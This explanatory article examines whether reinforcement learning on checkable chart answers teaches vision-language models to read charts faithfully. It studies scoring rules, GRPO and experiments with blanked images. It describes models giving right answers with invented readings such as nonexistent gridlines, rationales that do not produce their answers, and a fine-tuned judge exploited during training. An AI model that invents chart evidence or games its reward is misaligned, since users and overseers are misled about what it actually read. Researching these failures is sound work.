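# Does training on checkable chart answers teach models to read charts faithfully, or to mislead?

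## How models learn to answer questions about charts, and three ways they can mislead

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, search documents and find information in charts, such as the highest value of a line, the taller of two bars or the change in a rate between two years. Developers now train many of these models on chart questions by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each response and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score depends mainly on whether the final answer matches a stored answer.

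This training rewards correct answers. It does much less to shape the rest of the response, such as the description of the chart, the steps of the calculation and the choice of adjectives, which a person who asks about a chart also reads. The training could therefore produce models that read charts faithfully, or models whose fluent accounts of a chart leave the reader with a false belief.

### From an image to an answer

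*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on vision-language models, divides these models into three components. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors. In a common design, it cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and computes a vector for each. A language model, the kind that runs a text chatbot, writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A third component connects the two, so that the language model can use the image vectors as it writes. The models in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, have these three components.

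Each new token depends on the image, the question, all the text so far and what the model learned in earlier training. A model trained on thousands of articles about American taxes may produce a correct tax rate with little help from the picture. A correct answer alone therefore does not establish grounding, the term researchers use for the dependence of a model's text on what the image shows.

In chart question answering, a model answers questions about an image of a chart. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for this task. Its 20,882 charts come from the data platform Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts. One question is about the year in which opinions of Brazil's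 economy diverged most. Answering it requires calculating the gap between two lines on the chart for every year and picking the largest. In a sample of the human-written questions, about three quarters required several operations of this kind.

Two crowdworkers answered each human-written question, and their answers matched exactly only 61% of the time. In a sample of 500, agreement rose to about 79% when the researchers allowed for typos and differences in wording. Where the crowdworkers disagreed, the researchers chose by hand which answer to store. For scoring numerical answers, they used a lenient rule called relaxed accuracy, which accepts anything within 5% of the stored answer.

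ChartQA is now dated. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor, points out that it consists mainly of bar, line and pie charts with the numbers printed on them. A model can answer many questions about such charts by copying a label. *ChartM3* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models with strong ChartQA scores often do poorly on the more complex charts of real applications. *ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing chart benchmarks for concentrating on the final answer and ignoring the reasoning steps before it, a criticism that matters more for misleading answers.

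Training for this task usually comes in stages. After pretraining a model on large collections of images and text, developers apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is given an image and a question and learns to predict an example answer token by token. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this procedure for medical scans, and it works the same way for charts. If the example includes worked reasoning, the model learns to imitate that too. The GLM developers use this stage more to teach a way of responding than to add knowledge. The model learns to write out its reasoning and then put the final answer in a marked place where a program can find it.

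Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model using scores that a fixed rule computes, rather than worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives checking a mathematical answer against the true one as a standard example. *HopChain* (2026) describes a version for vision-language models, in which the model receives an image and a question and writes a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The response scores 1 if the answer is equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise.

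Chart researchers commonly pair this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares their scores. *Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses per question. If five of the eight end in the right number, training makes those five more likely, including whatever reasoning led up to the number. Chart-RL also rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but this does not test whether the reasoning is true. Xu and colleagues state that their reinforcement learning uses only questions and final answers, not the reasoning paths in their dataset.

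The method raises scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 448 difficult charts, and its accuracy on MultiChartQA, a test that often requires combining several charts, rose from 35.2% to 41.1%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy to 32.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning from a stronger model reached 39.1%, so the method's advantage over that approach was about two points, and it was only 0.3 points on a second benchmark, ChartInsights. These figures count right answers and don't measure the quality of the rationale, the reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer.

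### Why charts suit this training

A program can score answers about charts more easily than free descriptions of photographs, because most charts are drawn from a table of numbers, while nobody has a complete record of what a photograph shows. Anyone who has the table can compute the answer to a question about a maximum, a difference or an average. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for applying rule-based rewards to charts. Masry and colleagues obtained the underlying tables for three of their four sources but had only the images for Pew.

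Researchers can go further and make the charts themselves. In *ChartVerse*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write plotting code, which contains every value in the chart. Another model writes a short script that computes an answer from those values. A model then writes a question to fit the answer and tries to answer it from the code alone. The researchers discard the item if the result differs from the script's. Usually, a model writes the question first and then answers it from the image, which lets its mistakes into the stored answers. Finally, a vision-language model attempts each question three times from the image. The researchers keep the questions it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and set aside the hardest for a reinforcement learning set of about 40,000.

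This gives an accurate answer key at a scale that human annotators could not match, but the key can still differ from what the image shows. Xu and colleagues generated 142,000 question-and-answer pairs on 38,000 charts in a similar way. They found that the plotting code and the finished image can disagree in complex charts, and that in some charts other elements cover part of the data. They added filters for both problems.

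The other gap is harder to filter out because it exists even when the chart contains no error. The data behind a bar chart stay the same wherever its axis begins, so the stored answer to "How many points higher is the second bar?" is the same whether or not the drawing exaggerates the difference.

### Two bars and three failures

A television chart shows how different two such drawings can look. In 2012 the top US income tax rate was 35%, and it was due to return to 39.6% if the Bush tax cuts expired. Fox showed the two rates as bars on a value axis that started at 34%, as FlowingData's *Fox News continues charting excellence* (2012) noted. Media Matters' *Dishonest Fox Chart* identifies the programme as Cavuto's on Fox Business. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019), a study of such axes, reproduces the chart.

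When the axis starts at 34, the first bar is 1 point tall and the second is 5.6, so the second is 5.6 times as tall. (Correll and colleagues round this to six; FlowingData put it at around five.) When the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 1.13 times as tall, which matches the ratio of the rates. The rise is 4.6 percentage points, or about 13% of the old rate.

A model can fail in three ways when it answers questions about both drawings, with the rates printed above the bars and no gridlines.

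The model may misread the chart, stating a wrong answer about it as fact. For example, when asked how many times as high the new rate is as the old one, it looks at the chart whose axis starts at 34 and writes, "The new rate is more than five times the old one." It has compared the heights of the bars instead of the rates themselves. An automatic check against the stored answer of 1.13 catches this error, but only if someone thought to ask this question about this kind of chart.

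If asked instead for the rise in percentage points, the model might write, "The gridlines are five points apart. The first bar ends on the 35 line and the second just under the 40 line, at 39.6, so the rise is 4.6 points." The answer is right and earns full reward, but the chart has no gridlines, so nobody could make the measurement the model describes. This is an invented reading, meaning a rationale that cites values or features the chart does not show, whether or not the answer is right. Dahiya and Saini study right answers of this type in *Beyond Answer Correctness* and argue that a test of answers alone cannot reveal them. The invention does little harm here because the number is correct, but it becomes harmful when a reader relies on the rationale to decide whether to trust a number that is harder to check.

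The remaining failure is a false impression, a wrong belief about the size or meaning of a difference, left by statements or drawings whose numbers are correct. Asked to describe the chart whose axis starts at 34, the model writes, "The top rate climbs from 35% to 39.6%, and the second bar is more than five times as tall as the first." Both statements are correct, but a reader who has not looked at the axis will think that the tax burden is about to multiply. The statistics writer Darrell Huff, whom Correll and colleagues quote, wrote of a chart with a cut-off axis, "Nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives." Correll and colleagues found that the exaggerated impression persisted even among participants who reported the values accurately.

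Wording can also mislead readers, regardless of the axis. Correll and colleagues describe the tax change as a "4.6% increase", meaning percentage points. A reader who takes this as a relative change will think the new rate is about 36.6% and underestimate the rise.

It is harder to judge whether an impression is false than whether an answer is. Correll and colleagues reject a clean division of charts into honest and dishonest, because no general standard sets how large or important a difference should look. They also reproduce a temperature chart whose axis starts at zero degrees Fahrenheit, which flattens the warming trend until readers cannot see it, so a zero baseline does not guarantee a faithful chart. Their objection is sound, but some impressions can still be shown to be false. Whether 4.6 points is a heavy increase is a matter of judgement, but a response that leads readers to believe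 the rate has multiplied by five has given them a false belief that anyone can check against the data.

### What "mislead" and "learned to mislead" mean

In ordinary speech, accusing someone of misleading often implies that they meant to. Philosophers usually build intent into related terms. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* describes deception as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* begins with a dictionary definition of lying that also requires an intention to deceive. If we defined misleading the same way, we would have to settle whether a vision-language model has intentions before we could say whether it misleads anyone about a chart.

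Some writers on AI define deception without requiring that the system aim to create false beliefs. Under the working definition in *AI Deception* (2023), a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also doesn't require intent, but it does require that the false belief benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adds that true statements and strategic omissions can deceive, and distinguishes deception from unintentional misleading.

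"Mislead" has a weaker meaning here than any of these definitions of deception. A response misleads if it causes a false belief, even without intent or any benefit to the model. All three responses about the tax chart can mislead. The invented reading can do so by making the reader believe that a measurement was taken when none was.

Saying that a model "learned to mislead" is a stronger claim, because it requires evidence that training raised the rate of the behaviour. Getting that evidence means testing the same model on the same questions before and after training. A high rate in a finished model is not enough. Dahiya and Saini found unsupported claims in 87.1% of a base model's correct responses, and their training then reduced the figure to 35.7%.

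*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical images, makes the right kind of comparison, between responses before and after reinforcement learning. It counted responses in which a model described something in the image although its answer stayed the same when the image changed. Their share rose modestly, from 38% before training to 40 to 43% after it. The study covered only radiology and other medical questions, so it does not show whether the same happens with charts. Its measure also does not identify invented readings, because a description can be accurate even when the answer does not depend on it.

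The choice of denominator can also change the conclusion. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 chart questions correctly before training, 20 of them with an invented reading, and 80 correctly after training, 32 of them with an invented reading. Users would see more correct answers based on invented readings after training, but the share of correct answers based on them would still be 40%. Training would have made the model right more often without making its correct answers any less faithful.

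## What the answer reward checks and what it lets through

A short program computes the reward for a chart answer. Its rules determine which mistakes lower the score and which have no effect on training.

### From a response to a score

The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on models that reason with text and images, finds the answer by looking for a marker such as "Final Answer:". It takes the text after the marker and strips out spaces, punctuation and stock phrases like "Answer is". If the result and the stored answer both look like numbers, including percentages, the checker compares them as numbers. Otherwise it tests whether they are equivalent mathematical expressions, and then compares them as text. It ignores everything before the marker, which in a chart question includes every value the model reported reading.

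For numbers, chart researchers usually test the relative error:

|prediction − truth| / |truth| ≤ 0.05

If the stored answer is 35, any answer from 33.25 to 36.75 passes. Relative error is undefined when the stored answer is zero, so *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) puts a tiny number in the denominator. In practice, only an answer of zero then passes.

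Developers use different checks for different kinds of answers. The reward system in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* applies a relative tolerance to numeric chart answers. For text, it first checks for an exact match with the reference answer. If there isn't one, it uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training visual reasoning, has separate checks for words, multiple-choice letters, lists and numbers.

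The program then adds a format score. In *BIGCHARTS-R1*, Masry, Puri and colleagues (2025) give one point for the required structure and up to one more for the answer. If the answer check is pass-or-fail, a well-formatted response scores 2 when its answer is right and 1 when it is wrong.

### One score for the whole response

GRPO turns these scores into a training signal by comparing the responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage:

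advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose we ask a model how many percentage points the top tax rate rises between the two bars, and it gives four responses, all in the right format. In the first, it reads the printed labels, 35% and 39.6%, and subtracts to get 4.6. In the second, it cites gridlines that the chart does not have and also gets 4.6. In the third, it reads both labels correctly but subtracts incorrectly and answers 5.6. In the fourth, it misreads the second label as 39% and answers 4. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

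*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), a paper on dividing credit within a response, notes that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the invented gridlines in the second response as strongly as the real labels in the first. It also discourages the two correct readings in the third response along with the faulty subtraction.

If all four answers had been right, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The model would then learn nothing from the group, even if three of the four rationales were made up. Many recipes, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Masry, Puri and colleagues, also subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the model's behavior changes, but it doesn't discourage made-up readings if the starting model already produces them.

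The case for optimism rests on what happens over thousands of groups. Training makes a way of reasoning more likely when it earns the reward more often than the alternatives. If careful reading led to the right answer 80% of the time and invention 50% of the time, training would favour careful reading without checking any rationale. This is a good argument for charts without printed numbers, where reading the bars is often the only dependable way to get the answer. It is weaker where the answer is easy to get by other means, such as from a number printed above the bar or from the model's memory. A response with an invented measurement can then earn the reward just as often as a faithful one.

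### What a 5% margin allows

The 5% margin is older than this kind of training. Masry and colleagues adopted it for ChartQA from an earlier benchmark, PlotQA, to allow for small errors by software that extracted a data table from the chart image. *ChartAgent* (2025), which presents a system for answering chart questions, uses the same margin and lists nine other works that do. Current models read the image directly, so the original reason mostly no longer applies. Some margin still makes sense when a reader has to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar.

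On the tax chart, the margin is wide compared with the difference between the bars. A reading of the first bar passes anywhere from 33.25 to 36.75, and a reading of the second from 37.62 to 41.58. If a model answers one question about each bar, both answers can pass while the gap between them is anywhere from 0.9 to 8.3 points. The true gap is 4.6. The relative increase between passing answers can be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, when the true increase is 13%. The lowest passing value for the first bar is below 34%, where the Fox axis starts.

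When bars are closer in value, both readings can pass even if they reverse the order of the bars. This can happen whenever the larger value exceeds the smaller by less than about 10.5%, because the two accepted ranges then overlap. For example, if the true values are 48 and 50, readings of 50 and 48 both pass.

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) reports that human estimates from charts without printed values consistently fell within 2% of the truth, closer than the 5% rule requires, and its benchmark uses 2% as the margin. On the tax chart, that margin would narrow the implied gap to between 3.1 and 6.1 points. A question that asks for the rise itself would narrow it further, even under the 5% rule, because only answers from 4.37 to 4.83 would pass. Training therefore checks a comparison much more strictly when a question asks about it directly.

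The 5% margin works worst for years. Five percent of 2008 is about 100 years, so under the rule as Masry and colleagues state it, an answer of 1910 would pass when the correct answer is 2008. *EvoChart* (2024) also criticizes the rule for treating 1995 and 2008 as the same answer. The ChartQA question about when opinions of Brazil's economy diverged most asks for a year, so a program that applies the rule literally would accept any year on the chart. *EvoChart* instead labels each question strict or flexible, requiring the exact value where the chart prints one and allowing the 5% margin only for estimates.

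*ChartQAPro* changed part of the rule. It requires an exact match for years, multiple-choice answers and true-or-false claims, and gives partial credit for nearly correct text answers. It keeps the 5% margin for all other numbers. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding*, from 2026, uses the same mix of rules but still scores ChartQA with the older 5% rule.

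Masry, Puri and colleagues drop the cut-off during training. Their reward for a numeric answer is

1 / (1 + relative error)

which falls smoothly as the error grows. A reading of 33.25 for the first tax bar earns 0.95 instead of full marks, so the model gains by being more precise. But nothing earns zero as long as it is a number. A model that compares the bar heights and says the new rate is 5.6 times the old one, when the truth is 1.13, still earns 0.2. Low guesses also cost less than high ones: half the true value earns 0.67 and double the true value 0.5.

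The published formula has no exception for years, so an answer of 1995 earns 0.994 when the truth is 2008. The effect on training depends on the other responses in the group. If two answers are 2008 and two are 1995, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the tiny difference in reward, and the advantages are +1 for 2008 and −1 for 1995. If one answer is 2008, one is 1995 and two are not numbers, both years get an advantage of about +1.

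### Three recipes and their gains

Zhang and colleagues (Chart-RL), Xu and colleagues (ChartM3), and Masry, Puri and colleagues (BigCharts-R1) all trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters. Masry, Puri and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version.

Chart-RL has the simplest reward. It scores an answer 1 if the relative error is within a threshold and 0 otherwise, but the paper does not give the threshold's value. A separate format score is also 1 or 0.

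ChartM3 uses a program to check multiple-choice and true-or-false answers for exact matches. For short written answers, it uses the language model Qwen3-32B as a judge. The judge receives the question, the trained model's answer and the stored answer, and returns 1 or 0. It does not receive the chart or the rationale, so it cannot penalize invented chart readings in the rationale.

A model in training can also learn to exploit its judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested different checkers in training on mathematics problems. This happened with one language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, and after about 450 steps the training reward diverged from true correctness. A rule-based checker stayed accurate, and so did the same language model without the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues use a general model that they did not fine-tune as a checker, so the result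 does not show a flaw in ChartM3, but it does mean that a rising reward from a judge needs a separate check.

BigCharts-R1 was trained in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. For the first, the researchers had Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 write plotting code for real charts from the web and other datasets, redrew the charts from that code, and generated about 1.8 million questions with worked reasoning. For the second, they used 32,297 questions from existing chart datasets.

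| Recipe and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ChartInsights | 36.4 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, their own test | 45.0 | 58.2 | 52.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, CharXiv | 54.3 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| Masry, Puri and colleagues, ChartQA | 75.1 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Masry, Puri and colleagues, CharXiv reasoning | 32.6 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

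The figures are percentages of correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter model. CharXiv is a benchmark of charts from scientific papers. The first three rows compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as alternatives, and the supervised model in the first row learned from worked reasoning by GPT-4o. In the last two rows, reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning.

The ChartQA row looks the most impressive partly because its starting score is low, for a reason unrelated to reading charts. Masry, Puri and colleagues asked the untrained model to reason before answering, and it scored 75.1%. Xu and colleagues, whose scoring differed slightly, tested the same model both ways, and it scored 74.8% with reasoning and 83.9% when it answered directly. So roughly nine of the 13 points gained seem to make up for the harm that reasoning did to the untrained model. To a large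 extent, the training taught the model to write a rationale without losing the right answer, which is useful but is little evidence of whether the rationale is true.

Some newer recipes, such as the one in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), score more than just the answer. *Chart-RL* by Bai, Dhanda and Jain (2026) of Amazon, which is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, uses a modest version of this approach. Its judge gives 1 for a right answer with reasoning that supports it, 0.5 for a right answer with reasoning that does not, and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on 500 ChartQAPro questions rose from 39.6% to between 62% and 63%, depending on the training algorithm.

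The half mark has less effect than it appears to. Bai, Dhanda and Jain sampled only two responses per question in their GRPO runs, and in a group of two the higher score always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower −1. A right answer with unsound reasoning therefore gets the full +1 whenever the other response is wrong. The half mark matters only when the other response is right and its reasoning is sound.

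### Transfer to new charts and harder questions

Models' gains from training persist on unfamiliar charts, which is the best evidence for the optimistic view that training teaches them to read charts faithfully. If they had only learned to exploit quirks of the training questions, those gains should disappear.

Zhang and colleagues compared training on easy and hard questions. An easy question asks for one value, such as the sodium content of sample 34. A hard one takes several steps, such as finding the model with the second-longest running time and then reading its accuracy. Training on 6,200 easy charts left the model slightly worse on both benchmarks, at 34.8% on MultiChartQA and 36.0% on ChartInsights. Training on the 448 hard charts raised both scores by four to six points. This may be because the model soon got about 90% of the easy questions right during training, so most groups of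 answers would have contained few wrong ones to learn from. On hard questions it started at about 20% and kept improving.

They also tested the model on charts redrawn with, for example, new fonts, hatched bars or a legend in a different place. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on 18 of 25 kinds of change, tied on five and lost on two, with an average lead of about two points. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the other benchmarks, so a small lead over it may not be an improvement over the untrained model. The two losses were on logarithmic axes (33% to 30%) and changes of scale (34% to 32%). Both differences are too small to prove much, but misleading charts often rely on their axes and scale.

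The other teams also found transfer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 questions did better than reinforcement learning on their own test, but reinforcement learning did clearly better on CharXiv. Reinforcement learning also raised the score on WeMath, a visual mathematics test, from 50.6% to 55.7%, compared with 51.2% for supervised fine-tuning. Masry, Puri and colleagues trained one model with each method on ChartQA alone, and the reinforcement learning model did substantially better on three other chart datasets. Zhang and colleagues report a 55.6% improvement on MathVerse, another visual mathematics test, but this is weak evidence because the score rose only from 1.8% to 2.8%.

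The gains that transfer seem to be mainly in working through a problem. On ReachQA, a benchmark that separates recognizing what a chart shows from reasoning about it, the ChartM3 model improved from 31.2% to 39.4% on reasoning but slipped from 60.3% to 58.8% on recognition. In BigCharts-R1, reinforcement learning slightly lowered scores on CharXiv's descriptive questions, which ask for simple information from the chart, with the larger model falling from 69.0% to 66.6%. The ChartM3 model, however, gained almost six points on the same kind of CharXiv question. Overall, there is stronger evidence for better calculation than for better reading.

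Another of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests the same thing. Training on ten hard charts raised MultiChartQA accuracy from 35.2% to 39.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all 448. Ten charts can hardly teach a model to read the many kinds of chart in that benchmark, so the training more likely made it use its existing skills more reliably. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute their own results to more frequent use of good reasoning patterns, not to new knowledge.

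### Right answers without a faithful reading

A model can reach the stored answer in several ways that do not depend on reading the chart correctly.

A model may already know the answer, as it may with the American tax rates of 2012. Researchers can measure how much such knowledge helps by training models without the images. General knowledge about charts can also supply the answer. One question that Bai, Dhanda and Jain discuss asks how far apart the totals of the blue and yellow bars are in a poll chart. Each colour stands for a group of voters whose percentages add up to 100, so the answer is 0. The researchers' trained models read all six bars correctly, but a model that assumed each group adds up to 100% would have earned the same reward without reading any.

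Multiple-choice questions make a right answer easier to reach. In ChartM3, the model answers each question seven times. If it guessed at random among four options, at least one guess would be right for 87% of questions, and training would reinforce whatever rationale came with the right guess. The effect of lucky guesses mostly averages out over many questions, but a model that can rule out implausible options will consistently beat chance. *ChartQAPro* reports higher scores on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than on most others, and suggests that the narrower range of answers is the likely reason.

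Multiple-choice options also hide misread values. Another question in the paper by Bai, Dhanda and Jain has a bar chart of pension fund assets from 2007 to 2014 and asks for a 2015 estimate, assuming the trend since 2010 continues. The options are 4,800, 5,200, 5,500 and 6,000 billion, and the three trained models chose 5,200. All three read the 2010 bar as about 2,200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model that the researchers tested for comparison, read it as about 1,800. The usual tolerance is 5%, and no true value is that close to both readings, so at least one would be marked wrong.

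The reward could not detect such an error. The trained models added the last year's increase, 700, to the 2014 value of 4,500, so they did not use the 2010 bar in the calculation. Even if they had used the average yearly increase since 2010, any reading of that bar from 1,100 to 2,500 would have led to the same option. A person who read the rationale to learn how large the funds were in 2010 would be relying on a number that the answer check had not tested.

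Errors can also cancel. A model that reads both tax bars one point too high, as 36 and 40.6, still gets the correct rise of 4.6. Matching errors can also cancel when a model divides one value by another. Subtraction and division are among the most common operations in chart questions.

Finally, a model may settle on an answer first and then write a rationale that leads to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 40 text-only reasoning tasks. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, forced the model to answer and checked how much the probability of its final answer had changed. If the answer was already as likely after a few words as after the full rationale, the rationale had not produced it. Training with an answer reward made answers less dependent on the reasoning in 19 of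 the 40 tasks. By the end of training, answers in 18 tasks barely depended on the reasoning. On such tasks, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

The same study found two exceptions. The answers did come to depend more on the reasoning where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and a little supervised fine-tuning on good worked examples beforehand had a similar effect. None of the three chart recipes produced gains near 50 points on the tests described here, but BigCharts-R1 includes the supervised stage, which Chart-RL and the ChartM3 experiment leave out. It is uncertain whether the benefit of this stage carries over from text to charts, and it depends on the worked examples being sound. To get such examples for ChartQA, Masry, Puri and colleagues gave Gemini the chart, the question and the correct answer and asked for the steps in between, so a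 model trained on them learns to imitate reasoning that was generated with the answer already supplied.

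## Whether rewarded answers teach a model to look at the figure

A model can get better at answering questions about images without getting better at reading the images. To find out how much of an improvement comes from the images, researchers can train the model without them and then test it with them. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, using geometry problems and simple plots of labelled points.

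### Training on gray canvases

The geometry problems came from Geometry3K, where each problem has a diagram. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the small model used in the three chart recipes, for 100 steps of GRPO with a reward for correct answers. In one condition the model saw the real diagrams. In the others it saw a written description of the diagram, no image, or a plain gray canvas. They ran each condition three times.

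| What the model saw in training | Accuracy with diagrams at test | Gain with diagrams at test | Gain with no image at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – | – |
| Real diagrams | 41.3 | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Written descriptions | 34.6 | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| No image | 31.2 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Gray canvases | 30.0 | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Accuracy is the percentage of 601 test problems answered correctly, and gains are in percentage points over the untrained model in the same test.

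Training on gray canvases produced about half the gain of training on real diagrams. The share was nearly four fifths for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, whose accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% with real diagrams and to 42.8% with gray canvases. That comparison used only one run per condition, and the 95% interval for the share of the gain is 64% to 92%.

The blind-trained model learned more than how to state its answer in a form the checker could find. The untrained small model failed to use such a form on 104 of the 601 problems. On the other 497, gray-canvas training still produced 51% of the real-diagram gain.

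A model trained without diagrams gained almost nothing unless it had them at test. Ye and colleagues' explanation is roughly that the model learned to reason better but still needed the diagrams for information. Suppose a problem asks for the longest side of a right triangle, and only the diagram gives the other two sides, 6 and 8. Before training, the model may be able to read both numbers but often get the calculation wrong. Practice on problems whose text contains enough information can teach it to apply Pythagoras's theorem reliably, even if it never sees a diagram. It still needs the diagram to supply the 6 and the 8 before it can work out that the answer is 10. Removing the image at test therefore shows whether a model uses it, but researchers have to remove it during training to find out whether the model learned from it.

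Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in an earlier study, *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They trained the same small model on Geometry3K with blank images or with diagrams from the wrong problems, and its accuracy on normal problems still rose. Across their experiments, corrupted training sometimes matched or beat normal training, and the larger model benefited more. They suggest that a few responses invent the missing diagram but reason soundly from the text, and that the reward reinforces this reasoning when the answer happens to be right.

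Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Thinking with Deltas*, calling models trained with ordinary answer rewards "blind reasoners". In their experiments on visual mathematics, removing the images barely lowered accuracy for GRPO and raised it for a GRPO variant. But the models that Ye and colleagues trained lost nearly all their gains without a diagram, so the label does not fit them. Benchmarks vary widely in how much their images matter, which may explain some of the disagreement.

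### How much a benchmark needs its images

The obvious measure is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it. On multiple-choice questions, this gives the model credit for guessing. Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy expected from chance:

blind retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On the benchmark BLINK, the untrained small model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without them. Guessing alone would score 37.7%, so the model was 11.6 points above chance with images and 3.2 points above it without them. It therefore kept just over a quarter of its above-chance accuracy when the images were removed. The simple ratio of the two scores, 83%, is higher because it includes the accuracy expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a visual mathematics test, the simple ratio is almost the same, 85%, but the model kept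 about 65% of its above-chance accuracy, so most of what it could do there did not need the picture.

The correction depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, the model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. Its blind retention is 79% if chance is set at zero, as it would be for open-ended questions, and −26% if chance is set at 50%.

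### Twin charts and pair accuracy

An overall score also doesn't show which visual skills have improved. To separate them, Ye and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked the model for a coordinate of one point, with varying amounts of help. In one version, an arrow marks the point. In another, the question names the point, and the model must find it before reading its position. In the version with the least help, the question only describes the point, for example as the lowest one, so the model must also work out which point that is. On a bar chart, the equivalent tasks would be reading a highlighted bar, finding and reading the bar for Germany, and finding and reading the tallest bar.

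Many of these plots are twin charts, two images with the same question and one changed visual fact. In one example, the question is the x-coordinate of the lowest of eight points. That point is K8 in both images, but it moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6.

Pair accuracy gives credit only when the model answers correctly for both images:

pair accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (Cₐ × C_b)

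The sum runs over all N pairs. Cₐ is 1 if the answer for the first image is right and 0 if wrong, and C_b is defined the same way for its twin.

A model that ignores the image uses only the question, which is the same for both images in a pair. If it always gives its most likely answer, it gives the same answer twice. For the K8 images, answering −1 scores 1 × 0 = 0, answering 6 scores 0 × 1 = 0, and any other answer scores 0 × 0 = 0. The same is true of every pair, so the model's pair accuracy is exactly zero. Its ordinary accuracy on the K8 images would be 50% if it always answered −1.

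This proof requires that no answer be accepted for both images. The 5% margin used for charts can violate that requirement when the two values are close. A useful twin of the tax chart might raise the second bar from 39.6% to 45%, so that the accepted ranges don't overlap. A model that merely recalled the 2012 tax rates would then get the original right and the twin wrong.

Geometry3K training raised the small model's pair accuracy mainly on marked points. Accuracy there started at 32.0% and rose by 14.3 percentage points after training on real diagrams and 13.8 after training on gray canvases, so the diagrams contributed almost nothing to the improvement. On named points, accuracy started at 45.5% and rose by only 1.8 percentage points with real diagrams, a change equivalent to zero under Ye and colleagues' statistical test. Training on gray canvases lowered it by 2.8 percentage points.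 The 7-billion-parameter model did learn a little from the diagrams, gaining 3.5 percentage points on named points.

### Grounding lost during long training

Keeping the real images throughout training does not guarantee that a model will keep reading figures accurately. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on real diagrams for 400 steps in two separate runs. During training, they tested it on geometry problems and on pairs of plots with a named point.

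| Training step | Geometry accuracy (run 1 / run 2) | Pair accuracy on named points (run 1 / run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 45.5 / 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 / 42.8 | 47.7 / 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 / 49.6 | 45.0 / 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 / 45.3 | 40.7 / 41.3 |

By the end, the model solved about two and a half times as many geometry problems as before training, but it was four to five points worse at finding a named point and reading its coordinate. A developer who compared only the geometry scores at steps 100 and 400 would see almost no change. But in the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong over those 300 steps, for a net gain of three correct answers.

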